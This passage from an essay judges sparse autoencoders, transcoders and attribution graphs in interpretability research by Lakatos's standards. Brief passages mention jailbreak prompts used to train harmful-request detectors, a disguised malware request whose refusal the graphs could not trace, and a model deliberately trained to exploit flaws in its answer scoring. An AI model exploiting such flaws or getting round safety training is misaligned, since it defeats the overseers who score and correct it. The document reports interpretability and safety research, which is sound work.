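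That explanation could protect the method from any result, since every dictionary size would be acceptable. But it also implies that narrower latents should have narrower effects, which can be checked and holds in the team's examples. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier". However, splitting could also come from the penalty, and Bricken and colleagues accept that the penalty may push dictionaries towards latents that are too specific.

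*Absorption*, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is worse because it makes a latent unreliable. For example, the features "starts with S" and "snake" might have perpendicular directions p and q. The word "snake" always has both features, so its activation vector might be p + q. A dictionary with a separate latent for each feature copies this vector using both latents, each with activation 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But a dictionary whose "snake" latent has the direction (p + q)/√2 could copy it equally well using that latent alone, with activation √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ.

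Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" latent is active for "sun" and "stone" but not for "snake". The reconstruction is just as accurate, because the dictionary never has to represent "snake" without the S. Unrelated features are less prone to this problem because they also occur separately. French text is sometimes formal and sometimes not, for example, so a dictionary with a combined latent for formal French would still need separate latents for French and for formality.

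A person who looked only at the texts that activate the first latent would see only words starting with S and would think the latent was perfect. To find the exceptions, they would have to check the words starting with S that don't activate it. If a latent for deception existed, it could likewise miss any type of deception that has its own latent.

### Four redesigns

In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed shrinkage with *gated* autoencoders, which compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first computation, so it no longer lowers the estimated strength.

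*Top-k* autoencoders have no sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest activations for each vector and sets the others to zero, and training minimises only the reconstruction error. The idea dates from 2014. A later version, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of vectors, so complicated vectors can use more latents than simple ones.

In *JumpReLU* autoencoders, each latent has its own threshold, and the penalty depends only on how many latents are active. For a single feature, the loss is (a − f)², plus a fixed λ if f is above zero. If the latent is active, the best value of f is a. With a = 2 and λ = 0.4, the best f is 2, which gives a loss of 0.4, while leaving the latent off would give a loss of 4.

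A penalty on the number of active latents removes shrinkage but not absorption. A dictionary without absorption uses two latents for "snake" and one with absorption uses only one, so the penalty still favours absorption. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, reported a side effect of the new penalty in 2025: JumpReLU and top-k autoencoders have some latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and often have no clear meaning.

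They traced this, for JumpReLU, to a penalty that depends only on the latents' average frequency. Ten latents that are each active on 2% of tokens receive the same penalty as one active on 11% and nine active on 1%. So they repaired this fault, which an earlier repair had introduced, by adding a term based on the square of each frequency. With frequencies in percent, the squares sum to 40 for the first group and 130 for the second. The new term removed most of the overactive latents, made the copies slightly less accurate, and left interpretability unchanged or slightly better.

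*Matryoshka* autoencoders, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, address absorption. They are named after Russian nesting dolls because the dictionary is divided into nested parts, from a small one up to the whole, and each part has to copy every vector on its own. Suppose the smallest part contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "snake" latent. If the "starts with S" latent is silent for "snake", the smallest part has an error of ‖p + q‖² = 2, but if it is active, the error is only 1. The exception therefore increases the training error, and Smith and colleagues thought the design had made substantial progress on absorption.

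Researchers predicted that the first three redesigns would reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active latents. This prediction was about autoencoders, so confirming it taught us nothing new about language models. Matryoshka autoencoders come closer to having a theory behind them, because their design is based on the assumption that networks arrange features from general to specific. But the main evidence for them is that they reduce absorption, the fault they were built to fix. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) continues this pattern by proposing another change to training.

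### Tests against simpler methods

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if latents are close to the concepts a model really uses, they should help with some task that matters outside interpretability. They chose detecting harmful requests. They expected a detector built on a few latents to be based on the essential concepts rather than on accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar examples than a linear probe on the full activations.

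They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts to Google's Gemma 2 9B, including several *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They then tested the detectors on prompts from different sources, with different jailbreaks. The linear probe had a probability above 0.999 of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 latents fitted it well but did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, which they called "the opposite of what we predicted". Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed about half the gap.

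The researchers offered several excuses for the autoencoders' poor results. "Harmful intent" may depend on many concepts, or on where the people labelling the data drew the line. They also came to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder would have won. Another experiment is harder to explain away, in which they trained linear probes on the autoencoder's copies of the activations instead of the originals. The difference was less than 0.001 on the training data, but the probes trained on the copies scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts. However harmful intent should be divided into concepts, the copies had left out information about it.

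The comparison was unfair to the autoencoders in one respect. The team had noticed that a latent for question marks separated the two classes, because all the questions were in the harmless set, and had then used latents to clean the data. Without this correction, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They included tasks with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, difficult conditions in which they expected latents to help. Latents sometimes did best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than those the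 researchers had published a few months earlier. They write in the post that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but they had repeatedly found an advantage for autoencoders that disappeared once they looked harder for a good alternative.

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests methods for detection and steering on 500 concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues summarise its results in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025). Four simpler methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model, detected concepts better than latents did. Prompting a model to write about a given concept, or training it further to do so, worked better than strengthening a latent.

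Dana Arad and colleagues replied to the steering result later that year. AxBench had chosen the latent that best *detects* each concept, and they argued that this is often not the latent that makes a model write about the concept. Steering worked much better when they chose latents by their effect on the output. This defence is reasonable, but in 2023 the best evidence that latents are real features was the match between what activates a latent and what the latent does. If the two often differ in larger models, that evidence does not extend to those models.

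### Random networks and random directions

High interpretability scores might reflect only the structure of the training text. Even in a transformer with random weights, the same word tends to produce similar activation vectors, so an autoencoder can find latents for particular words and topics. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an autoencoder on the result. They found many latents for single words but few others that made sense to them.

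In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues got a less comforting result. According to agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, they found that autoencoders with automated scoring seemed to do just as well on randomly initialised transformers as on trained ones. This is compatible with the result from Bricken and colleagues, who relied on human judgement. agarriga blames the scoring, and expects it to improve as language models write more specific descriptions. That may be right, but then the same scores can't count as evidence that latents in trained models are features. The latents' effects on the output can still count as evidence, because a random network has no learned behaviour for them to change.

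In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to the autoencoder itself. They first made artificial activation vectors of 100 numbers. Each vector was a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200, and they gave the autoencoders a dictionary of the right size. Because they had made up the features, they could count how many the dictionaries recovered.

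When all features were equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, although all three captured about 67% of the variation in the vectors. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, top-k recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. They found almost entirely the most common features.

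Accurate reconstruction does not show that a dictionary has the right features. Top-k's success shows that the task was possible and that the other designs failed because of their own flaws. Top-k is the oldest of the four ideas, and the newer ones did worse on this test. The test was somewhat unfair to Matryoshka, because the artificial features were independent of each other and so had no hierarchy for it to find.

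Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random. In one version, the dictionary consisted of random directions that never changed. In another, training could move each direction only slightly from its random starting point. The second version did nearly as well as full training:

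| Measure | Full training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation captured by the copies | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last measure concerns edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French.

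Training could still change the "near random" directions considerably. Korznikov and colleagues let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. At that angle, it can be the sum of 0.8 of its starting direction and 0.6 of any perpendicular direction learned in training. The version with completely fixed directions did clearly worse on two measures, scoring 0.58 for the copies and about 0.6 for the edits, so the results do not show that autoencoders learn nothing.

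The experiment does show that the standard measures hardly depend on whether the directions are right. A direction that must stay within 37 degrees of a random one can't come very close to most true features, yet its latent scores as well as any other. The interpretability probably comes from the encoder, which could still learn when to activate each latent. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. They present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method, and suggest that new designs should have to beat these constrained versions by a wide margin.

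### The case for discovery

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who later proposed the theory of atomic features, had already defended sparse autoencoders in a 2025 paper with Movva and another researcher. The paper divides the tasks into two groups. In the first, which includes detection, steering and the removal of dangerous knowledge, someone names a concept in advance and uses the autoencoder to find it. Anyone who can name a concept can collect examples of it, and a method trained on those examples will usually win, since the autoencoder's copy of the activations contains no information that the originals lack. In the second group, nobody knows the concept beforehand. Someone who has not thought of protest would not think to train a probe for it, but an autoencoder supplies a list of candidate concepts.

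Their main example is a study by Rajiv Movva and colleagues of what makes people read news headlines. An autoencoder trained on the headlines produced concepts such as protest, economic inequality and cats, which the researchers could compare with the number of readers. They also point to studies of how a language model does addition or plans a line of verse.

The distinction fits the record well, but it came after the negative results, so its agreement with them earns it little credit. It does have a testable implication, that autoencoders should beat other methods of *discovery*, but the evidence for this is thin. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find faults in datasets, then found that simple alternatives could do the same. The headline study shows that autoencoders can find patterns in text, which is useful to social scientists, but not that a language model uses those patterns.

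The defence is also a retreat from the hope of a complete list of features, which Cunningham and colleagues still called an "ambitious dream" at the end of their paper. A tool that only suggests hypotheses can be valuable even if it misses many features.

### The form for this shift

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, treats recoverability, interpretability and utility separately. The same separation helps here because the shift from neurons to sparse autoencoders was supposed to deliver all three, and the evidence differs for each.

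| | Original move, from neurons to latents | Later repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Neurons with several meanings, known by 2020 | Shrinkage, absorption and overactive latents, which the method itself produced |
| Change | A new unit; researchers kept linear representation and decomposability | A new penalty, activation rule or dictionary structure; the unit stayed the same |
| Plan | Written down in 2022, in fair detail | A general call for better algorithms in 2023 |
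| New predictions | Latents affect the output in ways that match their meaning; the method works on large models; latents cope better with unfamiliar data | Almost none about language models, apart from Matryoshka's hierarchy |
| Confirmation | The first in small models, the second in 2024; the third failed | Better copies and less absorption, but poor recovery of known features in three designs |
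| Cost | Information missing from the copies; dictionaries that disagree | New faults, and more settings to choose |

The original shift was progressive because researchers had planned it, it implied things nobody would have expected of neurons, and evidence not used to train the autoencoders confirmed some of them. Later failures do not cancel that record, but they limit what it supports. It still supports the claims that latents are readable and that many of them affect the model's output, but not that latents are the model's own features or that the model stores more features than it has dimensions.

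Researchers also need to repeat the comparison with neurons, because newer work finds the neurons of larger and more recent models much easier to interpret than those of the one-layer transformer.

The repairs do worse. They are not ad hoc₃, since improving the autoencoder was always part of the plan, though that plan was general enough to cover almost any change. Gated, top-k and JumpReLU autoencoders are ad hoc₁ if we take them as theories about language models, because they implied nothing new about how such models work. If we also take them to imply that better copies bring us closer to the true features, then the experiment with artificial features counted against that claim for JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which would make them ad hoc₂. Matryoshka autoencoders are the strongest candidate for an exception, but nobody has yet confirmed a prediction that depends on their hierarchy.

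A defender can object that researchers meant the repairs as tools, not theories. That is fair, but if so, a new autoencoder's higher scores don't confirm anything about features, and most autoencoder papers between 2024 and 2026 left the programme's theory of networks unchanged from 2023.

Better engineering may not remove absorption, just as better purification did not change the measured atomic weight of chlorine. Absorption arises because the objective rewards short descriptions, so a better optimiser would only find the shorter description more reliably. Researchers who want to avoid absorption have to change the autoencoder's objective, as Bussmann and colleagues did, or train it to reproduce something other than the activations.

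## Judging the second shift: transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer holds but not how the network computed it. A researcher who trained one on every layer of a language model might find a "Dallas" latent active in an early layer and a "Texas" latent active in a later one. The autoencoders would not show whether the first caused the second or whether both responded separately to the same sentence. From 2024, researchers tried to solve this problem by training sparse networks to imitate what a layer does to its input. They then used these networks to draw attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

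### Imitating a layer

The difficulty comes from the MLP layers, which contain the neurons. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, u + v − 1), where u and v are the strengths of two earlier latents. Raising u from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if v is 1, but has no effect if v is 0. The influence of one latent on another therefore depends on the rest of the input, and in a real layer it passes through thousands of neurons.

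*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one text may show that this latent activates another latent after the MLP layer. But English surnames might also activate that later latent, and Polish surnames might not activate it in other texts.

Their solution was the transcoder, which two other groups had proposed but not explored. It has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, so latent i again has activation fᵢ, reads along eᵢ and writes along dᵢ. But it takes an MLP layer's input vector x and is trained to approximate the layer's output vector y rather than reconstruct x. Training minimizes ‖y − y′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ), where y′ is the transcoder's output. A trained transcoder can replace the layer, and it needs only a few active latents at a time.

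One latent's influence on another is then easy to calculate. Latent i adds fᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and latent j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with eⱼ, so i contributes fᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) to the input of j. The factor fᵢ depends on the text, but dᵢ · eⱼ is fixed once training ends. Dunefsky and colleagues were most interested in the fixed factor because it describes a connection that holds for all texts.

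"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" compares transcoders trained on GPT-2 and two Pythia models with sparse autoencoders. In a blind rating of 50 latents of each kind, 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the autoencoder were judged interpretable. Transcoders also did at least as well at preserving the model's predictions for a given number of active latents, although the team lacked the computing power to tune both methods fully.

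A more demanding test was to work out what a latent does without seeing any text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues picked a random latent in GPT-2, traced which earlier latents activated it on a text whose words they kept hidden, and calculated which words would activate those earlier latents. They found semicolons at the current position, preceded by years such as 1973, surnames and an opening bracket, and guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in academic citations. When they looked at its strongest examples, these included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", from the text they had traced, and "(Robinson et al., 1984; Starkstein et al., 1988)". The first is weak support by Zahar's rule, because the latents active on that text had already revealed much of its wording. But the guess was about everything the latent responds to, and its other strongest examples might not have been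 citations.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) after noticing that latents in successive layers often repeat and strengthen the same information. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. One early Copenhagen latent can then replace the whole chain. The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. In the largest versions, about 88 latents were active on each token for the 18-layer model and about 235 for Haiku.

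### Building an attribution graph

To explain why a model chose a particular next word, researchers take five steps:

1. *Replace the layers.* They substitute the transcoder's latents for the neurons in every MLP layer.
2. *Freeze attention and normalisation.* Attention layers calculate how much each token takes from each earlier token, which is called the attention pattern. The model also rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. Researchers record both from the original model and hold them fixed, so that only multiplication and addition remain between one latent and the next.
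3. *Add error terms.* The latents never reproduce a layer's output exactly. Researchers add whatever is missing, separately for each layer and token.
4. *Compute the links.* The strength of a link is the source's activation times its effective weight on the target.
5. *Prune.* They remove the latents and links that matter least to the output.

For example, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and there is no rescaling. A "Texas" latent has activation 4 and writes along (0.6, 0.8), and a later "say Austin" latent reads along (0.5, 1). The effective weight is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1, so the link between them has strength 4 × 1.1 = 4.4. A "say a capital" latent with activation 3 writes along (1, 0) and adds 1.5. An error term of (0.6, −0.2) adds 0.1, so the three contributions to "say Austin" total 6.0.

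The links add up exactly, so they imply what should happen if someone changes one of them. Suppose the "say Austin" latent needs an input above 2 to be active. Without the "Texas" latent, its input would be 1.6 and it would switch off. The example also shows what freezing attention does. If the "Texas" latent is active on an earlier word, an attention layer has to carry its vector forward. When the frozen pattern passes on half of the vector, otherwise unchanged, the link is 2.2 instead of 4.4. (For a cross-layer latent, the effective weight uses the sum of everything it writes before the target's layer.)

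Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, so researchers prune it. They rank each latent by its influence on the output, summed over every path. If a latent supplies half of a second latent's input, and the second supplies 40% of the output's input, that path counts as 0.2. A direct link supplying another 10% of the output's input would raise the total to 0.3. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and cuts the explained behaviour by 20%. Researchers then manually group latents with related meanings.

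After the third step, the rebuilt model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. By Worrall's rule, this agreement is not evidence for the method, because the error terms are set to whatever values produce it. The evidence has to come from changing latents in the original model and checking the effects.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it could first identify the state and then recall its capital.

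In the graph, "Dallas" latents drive "Texas" latents, and the word "capital" drives latents for saying a capital. Both routes lead to "say Austin". Direct links also connect "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route works alongside a shortcut.

The team then changed these groups in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" latents, the "Texas" latents weakened but the "say a capital" latents hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" latents, the model produced words that were not capitals. In the most specific test, they replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" latents taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

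This result confirmed a prediction from the graph, but it was not a new fact in Lakatos's more demanding sense. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already found evidence of two-step recall by other methods. The graph did add details, including the separate step for saying a capital, which the team had not thought obvious.

### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a study of poetry that went against the researchers' expectations. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had set out to show that the model doesn't plan ahead. They expected it to write word by word and find a rhyme at the end, with one path in the graph for meaning and another for sound.

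Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" latents promoted latents for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the latents. When they suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a latent for "green", which they had found in another poem, the new line ended in "green". The change affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. They then added the "rabbit" or "green" latents in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the matching word. (One of the successes they print ends in "hare", so the figure may be slightly too high.) They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined,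 perhaps because the dictionary lacked the right latents or because the model doesn't always plan.

The programme did not predict planned rhymes in the way that Newtonian theory predicted Neptune. The claim that networks have understandable parts does not imply that they plan, and improvisation would have fit the programme equally well. The discovery shows what the instrument can reveal. The predictions that came true were narrower. They said that particular latents at a particular place would change how a line ends, and they held for poems that had not been used to find the latents. Because the researchers expected improvisation, they are also unlikely to have read planning into the graph.

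### Addition, and other surprises

Addition gave a less tidy result. For 36 + 59, one path through the graph estimates the sum as around 92, and another computes the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

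The same latent for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums, such as citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so the year of publication must end in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in a latent for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is among the best evidence for the method, because they had identified the latent's role in ordinary arithmetic and it had the right effect in a completely different setting.

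*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports which results its researchers had foreseen. Besides the rhymes, the general structure of addition surprised them. They were also surprised by a model that two other researchers, Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein, had developed to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers, because latents for those flaws were active in every conversation, not just the relevant ones. In other cases, the team had expected the outline but not the details. For example, they expected that a trick prompt could start a model on a harmful answer that it would then continue, but not that latents for the start of a new sentence would help it stop and refuse. They had not registered any hypotheses in advance, so this account of what they expected relies on their memory.

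### How much the graphs capture

These are the successes. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then covered only a small part of what the model was doing. The two Anthropic papers give several measures of what is missing:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts on which a graph gave satisfying insight | About a quarter |
| Same most likely next word as the original, without error terms (18-layer model) | 50% |
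| Error in reproducing the MLP outputs | 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Correlation between a latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it | 0.72 |
| Similarity in direction between predicted and actual effects, one layer after a change | About 0.8, where 1 is perfect |

The 50% comes from a difficult test, because the team used only words that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The last figure is more worrying than it looks because errors build up from layer to layer. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. Larger dictionaries did not help. They reproduced the layers' outputs better but were slightly less faithful on some measures. Work on sparse autoencoders had already shown that a dictionary can reproduce a model's activations accurately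 without finding the right components.

Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so a path that reaches one ends there. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's words, and the rest began in error terms. The problem is worse with unusual prompts. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused. People concerned with safety would want to understand this kind of input.

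The interventions also have limits. Researchers usually change a whole group of latents at once, often by large amounts, and report the layer at which the effect is strongest. They also hold earlier layers fixed in a way that guarantees some of the effects the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, which this setup does not guarantee. In one such test, the prediction failed. The model declines to answer questions about people it does not know, and the graph suggested that activating "unknown name" latents would make it decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but the model did not decline. The team describes failures like this as uncommon in its case studies.

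The new method still has an old problem because it keeps a sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. The latents also became more specific as the dictionary grew. Grouping latents by hand works around this, though *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* itself calls the practice ad hoc and subjective.

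### What frozen attention hides

Some behaviour depends mainly on which earlier words the model attends to. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reads "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Transformers often continue such a text with an *induction head*, a part of an attention layer that finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word after it. Researchers had understood this mechanism in small models for years, but the attribution graph shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this might count as a regression.

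The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. When the model correctly picked option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer to the letter B in the question. It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that information affected the output by changing the attention pattern. In Lakatos's terms, this is a loss of content, because the new method fails to explain something an older one explained.

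Attention is harder to explain because it depends on pairs of latents. How much the model attends from the current word to an earlier one depends jointly on a latent from each word. If each word has a hundred active latents, there are 10,000 pairs for those two words alone. Ameisen and colleagues suggested tracing such pairs and training sparse replacements for attention layers. By 2026 the OpenMOSS group had released a tool that adds attention to circuit tracing, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, had made it available. This part of the programme has followed its plan, although it is still unclear how many of the failed prompts work with the extension.

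### Interference weights

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted connections that hold for every text, and a transcoder supplies them. But these connections proved hard to interpret in practice. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, many led to latents with no clear relation to games.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) traces the problem to superposition, and the pentagon from 2022 shows how it arises. The toy network has to copy five features through two dimensions, so each feature needs only one connection, to itself, with weight 1. But because the features' directions overlap, there are also 20 connections between different features, ten with weight 0.309 and ten with weight −0.809. These are *interference weights*, by-products of the shared space that don't help the network. Keeping only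 the large weights would not remove them all, since −0.809 is nearly as large in magnitude as 1.

Most of the problem disappears on a single input. If only feature 1 is active in the pentagon, the unwanted connections leave the other outputs at zero, so a graph that shows only active features contains only the correct link. An attribution graph likewise leaves out any connection between two latents unless both are active on the prompt.

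Olah, Turner and Conerly write that avoiding interference weights was the "primary motivation" for studying attribution graphs. They had been concerned about these weights since before the toy models of 2022, and they think the weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model, which the field's most ambitious goal requires. (The note is informal, and they ask readers to treat all of it with low confidence.)

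They looked for ways to tell real weights from interference. When they trained a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions twice from different starting points, the real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in the two versions were unrelated. One could also delete each weight in turn and see whether the network performs worse, but 10 million latents have about 50 trillion pairs, which is too many to test. Another method, which takes less computation, is to rank connections higher when their latents are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on the latent for games, and many more of its top connections made sense. The method misses cases in which one latent always prevents another from becoming active, because the two never appear together.

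### A planned step or a retreat

The step from latents to circuits was planned, since the 2020 essay already held that weights connect features into circuits. Freezing attention was planned too. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, it is the first half of an approach that Nelson Elhage and colleagues set out in 2021, in which researchers explain a model's behaviour taking its attention patterns as given, and then explain the patterns.

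The restriction to single prompts is harder to explain as part of a plan. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues argued that the main reason to use transcoders was to find connections that hold for all texts. A year later, the best-known work with transcoders explained one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues write that the "North Star" of circuit research is understandable units with understandable connections that are valid everywhere, and that their graphs fall short of it.

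Lakatos would accept a simplification that its users know to be false, such as Newton's first models. But Newton knew roughly what came next. The researchers at Anthropic have less to guide them, because they want an account of the whole model but have no tested way to build one from a collection of single-prompt graphs. Lindsey and colleagues candidly call the method a stepping stone and think they will probably replace it with something significantly different.

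The retreat was also only partial. Ameisen and colleagues found readable general connections for two-digit addition by looking only at latents active on such problems. Lindsey and colleagues similarly traced general "harmful request" latents back to latents for particular kinds of harm. Researchers can therefore recover some of the general picture by limiting the analysis to one subject instead of one prompt. Two-digit addition is unusually favourable, though, because researchers can test every case.

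### Replications and criticisms

In August 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations published a joint post reporting that most of the work held up when they tried to repeat and extend it on small open models. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the Dallas prompt again activated "Texas" latents before "say Austin" latents, alongside a shortcut. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found latents for the ends of clauses and, by changing them, altered how the model continued the ambiguous fragment "Because the suspect changed the file".

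Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* examined how GPT-2 completes sentences about a war that lasted from 1711 to a later year. One latent is active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11, and it promotes larger numbers and suppresses smaller ones. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The result differs somewhat from an earlier account of the same circuit, partly because the latents are so narrow. Training that rewards sparsity may favour narrow latents whether or not GPT-2's own computation is divided that way.

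Addition raises the same doubt. Other researchers had found that language models place numbers on a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation, while attribution graphs show a table of separate cases. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry. They compare the graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. They also found that error terms often prevented them from tracing the important circuits.

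*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found that, in a toy model whose true circuit was known, a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations. The transcoder then produces the right output but misrepresents how the model computed it. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, and the online version describes the work as a one-week project.

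A calculation shows how a penalty could have this effect. Suppose a network computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A faithful transcoder uses two latents, each writing a vector of length one, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single cross-layer latent could read A and write both vectors. If the penalty is proportional to the length of everything a latent writes, concatenated into one vector, this latent's penalty would be √2·λ, or about 1.41λ. The numbers are the same as for the "snake" latent that absorbed the letter S, but here the lower-penalty solution hides the step from B to C.

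This bias should make a true chain look shorter, so it can't easily explain why a "Texas" step appeared between "Dallas" and "Austin". It could, however, have produced the direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues had warned of something similar in their Copenhagen example, where the cross-layer version hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other. In the joint tests, cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than ordinary ones on how much influence the latents capture, but that score does not show whether the steps are the model's own.

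The comparison with neurons is also unsettled. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did much better on their measures than neurons with weak activations set to zero. In 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits of neurons were as sparse as circuits of sparse autoencoder latents. They did not test cross-layer transcoders, so the results don't conflict, but the advantage of replacing neurons with other units is less certain than it seemed in 2025.

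### The form for this shift

Transcoders and the restriction to single prompts need separate columns, because researchers made the two changes for different reasons.

| | From autoencoders to transcoders | From general connections to single prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Latents show what a layer holds, not how the network computed it | Interference weights make general connections hard to read, a concern by 2022 |
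| Change | The sparse network imitates a layer; linear representation and decomposability stay | Graphs include only latents active on one prompt |
| Plan | Circuits since 2020; others proposed transcoders before 2024 | The stated goal was, and still is, connections valid for all texts |
| New predictions | Connections between latents reveal what a latent does | Changing a latent alters the output as its links imply |
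| Confirmation | The latent for semicolons in citations | Sacramento, the rhymes and the journal dates; the "unknown name" test failed |
| Cost | Error terms, and steps that may not be the model's own | No account of the whole model, and useful results on about a quarter of prompts |

The best argument that the development was planned is that researchers carried out a programme they had described years earlier. They found units, connected them and tested the connections. When interference weights blocked the general analysis, the researchers set that problem aside, as Lakatos thought scientists with a good plan should do with anomalies, and worked where they could make progress. The attribution graphs then led to predictions about rhymes and journal dates that nobody would have made from a list of latents.

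The best argument that the shift was an ad hoc repair starts from the same decision. Superposition should produce interference weights, so the problem with the general analysis was a consequence of the programme's own theory. Researchers didn't solve it but chose a form of explanation in which it doesn't appear. They filled the remaining gaps with error terms for each prompt and grouped latents by hand, and the published cases come from the minority of prompts on which this worked. None of this improved any general theory of how networks compute.

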